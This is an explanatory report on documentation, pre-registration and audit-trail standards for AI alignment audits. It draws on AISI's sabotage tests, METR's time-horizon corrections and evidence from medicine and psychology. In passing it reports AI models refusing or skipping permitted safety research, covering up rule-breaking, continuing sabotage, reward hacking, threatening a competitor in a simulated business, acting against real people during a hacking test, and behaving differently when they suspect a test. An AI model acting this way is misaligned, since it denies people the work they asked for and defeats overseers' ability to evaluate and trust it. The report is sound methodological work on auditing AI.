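# Pre-registration, audit trails and documentation standards for AI alignment audits

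## What an alignment audit is and what gets written down

An alignment audit is a structured investigation of whether an AI model tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. The auditor puts the model in constructed scenarios where it could deceive someone, sabotage a task or game a test, and looks at what it does. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, audit their own models this way before release, and some give outside organisations or government institutes early access to do the same. The results usually appear in a system card, a long document that the developer publishes alongside a new model.

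The published report of an alignment audit summarizes work that involved many choices about what to test, how to word the prompts, how to score the answers and what to leave out. Readers can check few of these choices. Several fields with the same problem, including medicine and financial auditing, responded with rules about what people must write down and when. Some researchers now want similar rules for alignment audits.

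### One audit from start to finish

In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent eight days evaluating an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation. The institute compared the snapshot with Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

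According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, AISI could test any behaviour related to misalignment. It began by choosing sabotage of safety research. AI companies use models as research assistants, and a model that learned the wrong values in training might do a safety project badly on purpose, which would leave later models less safe.

The scenarios came next. Each one cast the model as an assistant inside an AI company and combined four settings:

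- the aim of the research, which could touch on safety (making a model less inclined to preserve itself) or be routine (improving its mathematics)
- the activity, such as generating training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or some other model
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

Souly and colleagues chose the safety-related aims to provoke unusual behaviour, after experimenting with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of the Opus snapshot.

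To run a scenario, an auditor needs a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and control software around the model. AISI built its harness on Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic in which a second model, the evaluator, plays the user and makes up the output of every tool. AISI's version imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Each run produced a transcript, the full record of what the model received, wrote and did. The imitation was close enough that the tested models could barely tell transcripts of ordinary tasks from AISI's logs of real work. The evaluator could also rewind a conversation and try a different approach, which it often did when the model refused or remarked that this looked like a test. One run could then contain several branches with different outcomes, so Souly and colleagues counted outcomes in three ways: on the last branch, on any branch, and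 as an average over branches.

A judge model then checked the transcripts for sabotage. A judge model is a language model that scores transcripts against written criteria, and this one was given notes on what good and poor work would look like in each scenario. It flagged a small share of runs. The researchers read a subset of those and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the model being tested had given a reasonable justification for a less than ideal choice. They could not completely rule out sabotage, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

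AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models. The auditors also found, though they had not set out to measure it, that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus snapshot often refused to help with safety research. These refusals affect how to interpret the main result, because a model that declines a task has little opportunity to sabotage it. Souly and colleagues called their results "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage and listed the limits, including the narrow set of scenarios and the chance that a model would misbehave only when confident it would not be caught.

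Anthropic had published the system card, including AISI's conclusions, by 24 November, within days of the end of testing. The released model refused somewhat less and mentioned being tested somewhat more than the version AISI had tested, though Anthropic had seen no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour and expected that the same tests would again find no sabotage. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level of safeguards the model needed, based mainly on its capabilities. Anthropic had set benchmark scores in advance below which it would rule out the danger of the model automating AI research. Opus 4.5 roughly reached them, so the company also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. The account of the decision contains no comparable threshold for alignment.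 It cites a "preliminary alignment audit" and a judgment that the model misbehaved less than other recent models.

An outsider can see some of these steps much better than others:

| Step | Public | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of concern | The risk and the reasons for studying it | Which other concerns AISI considered |
| Scenarios | The four settings, with examples | The full scenario texts |
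| Harness | Petri's code; a description of AISI's additions | The full instructions to the evaluator |
| Runs | Rates, mostly as charts | The number of runs; the transcripts |
| Judge model | Its task and how often it raised a flag | Its full criteria; how much it missed |
| Human reading | The verdict on the flagged runs | How many runs people read, and their notes |
| Conclusion | The findings and their limits | Earlier drafts |
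| Release decision | Who decided, and the main reasons | How much AISI's result counted |

### Why a tendency is harder to test than a capability

Most testing of frontier models measures capability, such as whether a model can find a particular software flaw or answer a virology question. An alignment audit has to establish what the model will do when it has the chance to misbehave, which AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls "a significantly harder scientific problem".

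One reason is that audit findings can't be checked against a known solution, as answers to a mathematics problem can. Whether a weak piece of research is sabotage, a mistake or a defensible shortcut depends on how someone reads the transcript. For example, when Souly and colleagues let models work alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus snapshot often called the tool for declaring a task finished without attempting the task. Classifying this as a way of refusing, as the case study does, takes judgment.

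Rare behaviour is another difficulty. A capability test only needs the model to succeed occasionally, whereas even one act of sabotage in a hundred thousand could matter. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, independently each time, the chance that *n* runs all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. AISI's next round of sabotage tests, described in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), used 297 scenarios. With one run of each, a model that sabotages one task in a thousand would look clean about 74% of the time, even to a perfect judge. It would take roughly 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Some misbehaviour is much rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model sometimes covered up rule-breaking, and that the company's monitoring found clear cases in fewer than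 one in a million coding transcripts.

Auditors can get more signal by making misbehaviour more likely. In its second round, AISI also placed models in the middle of a task that another model had already begun to sabotage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% and 4% for two older Claude models, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. But a model may never encounter such a situation in real use, so the evidence is less direct.

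Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters more in an alignment test, where the model can simply behave well, than in a capability test, where it might hold back but can't exceed its abilities. The Opus 4.5 snapshot raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and in 17.1% when it reasoned first; for Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity, it found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite.

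Models can recognize a test partly from its subject, so a better harness can only partly prevent this. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model in the November audit could identify AISI's simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify because few real users ask for help with anything so sensitive.

The two sorts of test are not always separate in practice, because a capability test can also reveal a tendency. In July 2026, AISI was running a routine test of hacking skill when, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

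### Who audits, and what a result is worth to them

The developer's own team has the most access and resources. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could search training transcripts, inspect the model's internals and draw on many hundreds of hours of expert time. The developer also has the largest stake in the result, because an alarming one means delaying release or retraining the model. But developers have a reason to find problems, because they use new models inside their own systems first and suffer early from anything they miss. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as a coding agent, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review with about a dozen strands of testing. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only later, through monitored internal use, and disclosed this in the system card.

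Outside organisations have less at stake in any one product but need the developer's cooperation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information. An auditor paid by the developer may fear losing the next contract if its report is alarming, but if it reassures everyone and turns out to be wrong, it loses the reputation its business depends on. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry. An auditor's access can also be limited without any bad faith. Andon Labs, a company that runs models in simulated businesses, found an early version of Mythos Preview markedly more aggressive than its predecessors. For example, the model threatened to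 cut off a competitor's supplies to dictate prices. Anthropic called the finding valuable and regretted that it had been unable to provide the final model for testing.

A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, but it does have an incentive to find something alarming, because that helps justify its existence. AISI has also depended on developers' willingness to share models, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. As Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, this came weeks after AISI had reported the July incident, in which that model's predecessor took most of the unauthorised actions. No public evidence shows that the report led to the refusal. Politics can also block access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)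 relays a newspaper report that the US government had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and withdrew the request in October.

### Terms for what gets written down

Pre-registration means recording the questions, methods and analysis, with a date that others can verify, before the results are known. The plan may include a decision rule, which states in advance which results lead to which conclusion or action. Souly and colleagues mention no registered plan for the November audit. Such a plan might have named the sets of scenarios, said which of the three ways of counting branches would produce the headline figure, and stated how many confirmed cases of sabotage would change the conclusion.

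A test is confirmatory if the auditor fixed its question and decision rule before seeing the data. An exploratory test is an open-ended search whose questions may change as results come in. The refusals in the November audit were an exploratory finding. In the second round, the testers measured refusal deliberately and found almost none in Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. Exploration also shaped the first round's design. When even routine research tasks drew refusals, the auditors added a version of those scenarios that removed the evaluator's instructions to look for misalignment. Refusals then fell for Sonnet 4.5 and rose slightly for the Opus snapshot. Under a registered plan, adding this version would be a deviation, which is any difference between what the auditor planned and what the auditor did.

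An audit trail is the dated record that lets a reviewer trace a conclusion back to the tests and choices behind it. Financial auditors keep one in their working papers. Without one, a reader has to piece the history together from separate documents. For example, AISI's post on the second round reports that Mythos Preview continued sabotage in 7% of cases. Anthropic's system card gives the same figure, from an external tester that this part of the card does not name, and adds that the rate for an earlier checkpoint was 12%.

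A negative result means that a test did not detect the behaviour it was designed to detect, as when AISI found no sabotage. Its value depends on whether the test would have caught the behaviour had it been there. Auditors can check this with a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tried Anthropic's own audit methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But none of the three saboteurs had been trained to hide what it was doing.

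## How an auditor's choices can change the result

Auditors keep making decisions after the first transcripts arrive. They may find that a scenario confuses the model, that the judge model is too strict or that a tool keeps crashing, and they change the test accordingly. Most such changes are improvements. But auditors who have seen which way the results are heading can favour the changes that suit them, often without noticing. These are the main choices, with examples of how each could move the reported rate of misbehaviour:

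| Choice | Could lower the rate | Could raise the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | Dropping one as unrealistic after the model misbehaved in it | Dropping those where nothing happened |
| Prompts | Reminding the model of the rules | Telling it to reach its goal at all costs |
| Harness | Leaving out a tool that sabotage would require | Rewinding after a refusal and trying again |
| Token budget (how much text the model may process in a run) | Ending runs before an opportunity arises | Allowing much longer runs |
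| Judge model and its criteria | Requiring a stated intention to deceive | Counting any false statement |
| Exclusions | Setting aside bad runs as misunderstandings | Setting aside refusals |
| Stopping point | Stopping while the results are clean | Continuing until something turns up |
| Headline rate | The average over all scenarios | The worst scenario |

An auditor could have a good reason for any of these choices, and the effects can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a capability test, of hacking skill, in which AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI leaves open how much the harness matters in tests of misalignment, though it expects that harnesses built for longer tasks may also change which unintended behaviours appear.

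Stopping decisions also arise in research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with those of developers or users. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) tests how well models deceive other models in simple games. The researchers disclose that they cut some sample sizes after seeing consistently high success rates, leaving 20 to 40 runs per model in one game. They acknowledge that they may have missed rare behaviour as a result.

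### Flexibility that readers cannot see

Psychologists showed how much such choices can distort a result before anyone was auditing language models. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) produced statistical evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. They had students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and asked for their dates of birth. The Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger. The difference was statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

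The data were real and the analysis was standard, but the researchers' first write-up left out how they had arrived at it. They had tested 34 students, not just the 20 they reported, and dropped a third group that heard a children's song. They had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also asked a dozen questions, including one about Canadian quarterbacks, and used one of the answers, the age of the student's father, to adjust the comparison. Without that adjustment, the difference was smaller, and chance alone would have produced one at least as large about a third of the time.

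Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect. A single test would give a false positive in 5% of them. The rate rose to 9.5% when researchers could choose between two outcome measures or their average, 7.7% when they could add ten participants per group if the first test found no significant effect, 11.7% when they could adjust for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three groups. Combining all four raised it to 60.7%. They proposed disclosure rules requiring researchers to fix the stopping rule beforehand, list every measure and group, and report the results with and without any excluded data. *False-Positive Citations* (2018), by the same three researchers, particularly emphasizes pre-registering the analysis.

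Running only one analysis doesn't remove the problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write *y* for the data, *φ* for the choices about how to analyse them and *T* for the resulting test, and distinguish four procedures:

- *T*(*y*): only one test is possible.
- *T*(*y*; *φ*): several tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
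- *T*(*y*; *φ*_best(*y*)): the researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think psychologists usually run a single test, chosen in light of the data. Psychologists accused of fishing for results truthfully answer that they analysed the data only once. But a 5% error rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. In one well-known experiment, students seemed able to guess where a picture was about to appear, but only if the picture was erotic. The experimenter replied to critics that earlier research had led him to expect this. Gelman and Loken accept his account but object that guesses worse than chance would also have fitted the theory, because arousal might have interfered with the students' powers.

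An auditor looking for sabotage can face the same kind of choice. Suppose a model hands over a training dataset in which a third of the answers are wrong. If the model has behaved well everywhere else, the auditor may reasonably attribute the errors to incompetence. If it has just lied in another scenario, the same dataset looks like sabotage. The auditor makes a single judgement either way, but the final count of sabotage cases depends on the order and content of the other results.

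Gelman and Loken point out that forking paths matter much less when effects are large, samples are big and measurement is accurate. A model that sabotaged half its tasks would look bad under almost any analysis. Alignment audits are more vulnerable to this problem because they often use an error-prone judge model to search for rare acts.

### Two calculations

Suppose an auditor checks a well-behaved model for ten kinds of misbehaviour, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the auditor reports only the check that came out positive, readers can't know that the chance was this high.

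An auditor can change the result by choosing which runs to report. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, independently each time. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100 runs is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If the auditor tries five configurations (combinations of prompts, harness and settings) with 100 runs of each, and reports only the one with the least misbehavior, the chance of reporting none is 1 − (1 − 0.13)^5, or about 51%. An auditor who preferred an alarming result could report only the worst of the five, and would have a 23% chance of reporting a rate of 5% or more. An auditor who reported all 500 runs would expect about ten incidents, and would see none in only about one in 24,000 such audits.

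Real tests are rarely independent. Ten checks that share scenarios and a judge model will tend to produce errors together, which usually brings the chance of a false alarm below 40%. Configurations that share scenarios will also tend to come out clean together, which brings the 51% down towards 13%. The calculation also assumes that the model misbehaves equally often in all five configurations. If one prompt suppresses the behaviour, an auditor who reports the cleanest configuration will tend to pick that prompt, and more runs will not correct the mistake.

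### An experiment with models as research instruments

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) measures how easily a researcher can get a false result by adjusting how a language model is used. The models in the study label data for other research and are not themselves being audited, but the study is relevant to audits because judge models do this kind of labelling.

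Thomas and colleagues set up two tasks in which they knew there was no real effect. In one, models classified 100 scientific peer reviews as human-written or AI-generated. All the reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to capable language models, so the correct share of AI-generated reviews was zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The person had eaten less on the later day in about half of the pairs, so any clear tendency to choose that day would be an error, and one that would favour a researcher promoting a diet. A configuration counted as manipulated if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

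The study tested 11 configurations. Some were slanted, such as a prompt suggesting that polished wording might point to AI. Others changed only the randomness of the model's answers, or presented ten items at a time instead of one. These seemingly neutral changes could matter as much as the slanted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-generated in any configuration that showed them one at a time, but it labelled 11% to 13% of them as AI-generated when they were shown in batches of ten. For 11 of the 14 models released before the study was registered, each task had at least one configuration that gave a false result. One of the other three, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, gave no usable answers.

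The study tested a form of pre-registration as a remedy. The researcher works out the whole procedure on existing models, registers it along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model to come out. Because that model doesn't exist yet when the procedure is registered, nobody can tune a prompt to it. Across all 20 models in the study, a configuration that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

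Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure, which they registered on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Of the seven configurations that had given false results on the previous model, six did not give them on Grok 4.20. The protection was weaker against a researcher who chose the configuration strategically, but the manipulation still failed to carry over to the next model at least 60% of the time. When they added real effects of known size to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

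Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not have been enough to prevent a false result. Four of the six models released after registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration, and a researcher free to search configurations would have found it.

The benefit on the diary task is hard to measure, however, because the bar for a false result was low, at 53%. Flipping a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues chose this bar to catch small shifts, and note that a conventional significance test would require 59%. Only two diary results got that high, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Many of the 44 manipulated cases may therefore have been luck, and would have been unlikely to repeat on the next model anyway. Pre-registration is partly meant to keep lucky results out of the literature, but the 73% does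 not show that the remedy works against a prompt with a strong and consistent slant. Both tasks were also simple two-way choices, whereas a judge model has to score long transcripts.

An auditor can't adopt the procedure unchanged, because the audit concerns a particular model, not whichever comes next. The closest equivalent would be to fix the scenarios and the judge's instructions before receiving the model.

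### Corrections that readers need to see

Some choices made after seeing the data are clearly right. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates each model's "time horizon", a measure of capability. It is the time a human expert would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's successes at first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of them came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring without doing the work. When METR stopped counting these as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

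A model that finds a way around a task hasn't shown that it can do the task, so the lower figure is the better measure of skill. The correction was also part of METR's regular procedure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a harness using a small development set of tasks, run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, and flag suspicious runs automatically and by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide their scores. Even so, the decision cut the result by more than half, and a reader who saw only one of the two figures couldn't tell how much difference it had made. In an alignment audit, the runs that METR marked down would themselves be evidence of misbehaviour.

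The next case was less tidy. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on what to do about it:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
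| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR published all three and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. If so, the rate of cheating also depends partly on the evaluator's choices.

### Bias towards alarm

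Developers gain from a clean audit, so outsiders tend to worry about bias towards reassuring results. But people who study dangerous behaviour may also want to find it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on scheming has been biased towards finding it. They work at AISI, which has some institutional interest in alarming findings, so they are not defending their employer's position.

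"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers raised chimpanzees almost as their own children and recorded the most impressive signs, such as "water bird" for a swan. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace filmed and counted everything his chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange.

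Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on AI. One is reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. Accounts of this often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser. Loose scoring criteria are another. In a study of models cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves that might have been meant to confuse the opponent, but could just as well have been bad chess. (The same study found OpenAI's o3 trying to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they accept as cheating.)

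Summerfield and colleagues object that in many scenarios the researchers have written in the misbehaviour. If the instructions tell a model both to achieve its goal at all costs and to shut itself down, it is likely to waver. They suggest running the same conflict with a harmless cover story, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If it wavers there too, the original result is better evidence about contradictory instructions than about survival. They also object to describing models as "pretending" or "willing" where simpler explanations remain. They attribute much of this to motivated reasoning, since most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who expect very powerful AI soon. Their recommendations include control conditions, proper counts and pre-registration.

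The criticism is strongest against studies that claim to measure how often a model would misbehave in practice. An auditor may only want to test a developer's claim that its model never blackmails anyone, which a single genuine transcript would refute without a control group. Anthropic presented its blackmail experiment, one of the paper's main targets, as a stress test, not an estimate of ordinary behaviour. The paper's objection to mental language is weaker than its other objections. Deception usually means trying to make someone believe something that the deceiver does not, so a test for it has to attribute something like beliefs to the model. Even if a model is only playing a character, the character that users normally meet still matters for safety.

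Summerfield and colleagues also anticipate the reply that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because missing it could be catastrophic. They answer that letting the stakes influence the assessment of evidence leads to groupthink and undermines the field's credibility. A decision rule can accommodate both positions by setting a low threshold for precautions, so that even a small measured rate delays a release, without anyone adjusting the measurement itself. Summerfield and colleagues do acknowledge that models change every few months and that a study with every possible control might arrive too late to be useful.

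Later work accepts part of the criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) agrees that some experiments have lacked hypotheses and have confused what a model can do with what it tends to do. It still finds the behaviour concerning, and looks for better evidence in incidents outside the laboratory. *SchemeArena* (2026) describes tests that vary one feature of a scenario at a time, and measures separately whether models scheme on their own and whether they can when given guidance.

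Even with better experiments, auditors can interpret the same result in different ways. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it could be more worried if a future model showed much less visible misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Both inferences are reasonable, but an auditor who accepts both without saying beforehand which findings would count as bad news can interpret almost any rate of misbehaviour as either reassuring or alarming.

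## What pre-registration has achieved in medicine, psychology and economics

Most of the evidence on whether pre-registration works comes from fields that adopted it long before anyone proposed it for alignment audits. None of the studies in this section concerns AI, but the rules that people now suggest for audits resemble ones that doctors, psychologists and economists have already tried, and some of those rules did very little.

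### Three arrangements with one name

The simplest form of pre-registration is an entry in a trial registry. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious diseases there. An entry gives the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria and locations, along with its primary outcome (the main measure for judging the treatment) and any secondary outcomes. Many major medical journals will not publish a trial unless it was registered in advance. The database keeps dated versions of each entry, so anyone can look up what the researchers originally intended to measure. But an entry can leave the method of data analysis unspecified, and no one in particular is responsible for comparing the entry with the finished paper.

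A pre-analysis plan goes further by setting out the hypotheses, the outcome variables, the rules for cleaning the data and the statistical model. Psychologists usually mean a plan like this by "pre-registration". Economists often don't. The American Economic Association invites researchers to attach a plan to their entry in its registry, but only about half do, and the association doesn't vet the plans. A plan limits researchers only on the choices it specifies, and only if someone later reads it.

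A registered report is a journal article whose question, methods and analysis plan are peer reviewed before the researchers collect any data, so they can still make changes the reviewers request. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the incentive to find a positive result, because the paper will be published either way.

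### Fewer positive results

If researchers had been picking their best-looking results, pre-registration should make positive results rarer, and in heart medicine they did become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered before publication.

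Kaplan and Irvin suspect that investigators in the earlier period could measure many outcomes and then present the most favourable one as the main result. The registered trials offer some support for this. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main result afterwards, almost half of the 25 trials might have counted as successes, not far below the earlier rate of 57%.

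*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Parapsychologists had tried a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychologists did. These too contained fewer significant results than the field's ordinary articles, according to *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026).

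If researchers reported every test, 96% would be an oddly high share of positive results. Suppose that a share *π* of hypotheses are true, that a study detects a true effect with probability *w* (its statistical power), and that it gives a false alarm with probability *α*. With full reporting, the expected share of positive results is *πw* + (1 − *π*)*α*. Researchers conventionally aim for a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With those values the share can't be above 80%, even if every hypothesis is true. The 96% must therefore reflect some selection, unless psychologists are almost always right and run far more powerful studies than the convention requires. The 44% is compatible with full reporting, but the share of true hypotheses can't be inferred from it without knowing the studies' power. About half of the hypotheses were true if the power was 80%, but 87% were true if it was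 only 50%.

More recent comparisons show smaller gaps. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between brain measurements and psychological traits.

| Comparison | Counted as positive | Registered | Not registered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
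| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | Benefit on the primary outcome | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | First hypothesis supported | 44% of 71 registered reports | 96% of 152 |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Hypothesis fully supported | 61 of 134 (45.5%) | 608 of 1,072 (56.7%) |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | At least one significant link | 21 of 26 (81%) | 475 of 489 (97%) |

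The figure for registered brain studies rests on only 26 papers. Bennett and colleagues describe the gap they found as negligible by a standard measure of effect size. But when they calculated how many articles they needed, they assumed that a difference of about ten percentage points would be meaningful, and they found a difference of eleven. Their methods included both criteria but didn't specify which would take precedence if they conflicted.

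In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 psychology studies that had earned a badge or prize for pre-registration with 193 related studies that were not pre-registered. They expected the pre-registered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences.

### Registration with and without a plan

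Economics makes it possible to study registration separately from planning, because so many economists register a trial without writing a pre-analysis plan. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,992 test results from 314 randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They counted 83 of the trials as pre-registered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

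They looked for p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant, and publication bias, which means that significant results are more likely to be published. Both should be visible near the threshold of significance. An estimate divided by its standard error gives a *z*-statistic, and a result is significant at the 5% level if the absolute value of *z* is above 1.96. Small differences in *z* are mostly due to chance, so the number of results should not jump suddenly at 1.96. If there are many results just above 1.96 and few just below it, researchers or journals have probably been selecting for significance.

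Registration alone made no visible difference. Among results close to the significance threshold, about the same share were significant in registered and unregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the trial was registered, and 1.67 times as likely if it was not.

Analysis plans did seem to reduce the bias towards significant results. Among registered trials, the share of near-threshold results that were significant was about ten percentage points lower for trials with a plan. A significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one when there was a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when there wasn't.

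This finding is weaker than it first appears. Brodeur and colleagues did not include the analysis of plans in their own pre-registration, and they label it exploratory. The difference in near-threshold results disappeared when they used the 10% significance level, and also when they compared trials that had plans with trials that were never registered. Plans may have restrained the economists who wrote them, but the economists who registered without a plan may also have been an unusually bad group, perhaps because some of them wanted only the credit for registering.

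### Why these comparisons don't settle causation

Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show that registration caused the decline, but their data make some other explanations less likely. Later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since about the same share tested the treatment against a placebo (60% before 2000, 64% after). Industry funding was common in the later trials, but it should have led to more positive results. The decline could still be due to improvements in ordinary heart care, which left less for a new treatment to add, or to the institute's greater involvement in designing the trials it funded.

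Further analysis of the same 55 trials could not separate the effect of registration from the effect of anything else that changed around 2000, because every trial from that year onwards had prior registration and no earlier trial did. The timing also raises a doubt about how registration could have worked. At least 12 of the 25 registered trials had started before the 1997 law that created the registry, so registration can only have committed researchers to their choice of outcomes partway through those trials.

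Comparing groups from the same period avoids this problem but introduces another, because researchers choose whether to register. A psychologist who wants to retest a doubtful finding has more reason to seek a journal's promise to publish than one who expects a clear positive result. Registered reports would then contain fewer positive results even if reviewers did not improve any study plans. Brodeur and colleagues could adjust for the journal and some author characteristics, but not for how honest or careful the authors were.

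Medical studies of registration requirements, which leave researchers less choice, have reached different conclusions. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished 2015 study that found no change in the pattern of results near the threshold for statistical significance after medical journals began to require registration. They also cite a 2022 study that found registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsors.

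### Plans that nobody followed

Pre-registration can't do much if researchers ignore their plans, and many do. In medicine they usually do this through outcome switching, in which a paper drops or demotes a planned outcome, or adds a new one, without telling readers. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 against its protocol or registry entry. Although they accepted any change that had been disclosed, they found discrepancies that called for a correction in 58 of the 67 trials. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added an average of five undeclared outcomes per trial.

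The 58 include trials with fairly minor omissions, so the figure doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong. An earlier review of 27 studies of the same problem, cited by Goldacre and colleagues, gives a better idea of how serious it was. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that examined whether the switches affected statistical significance, switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials.

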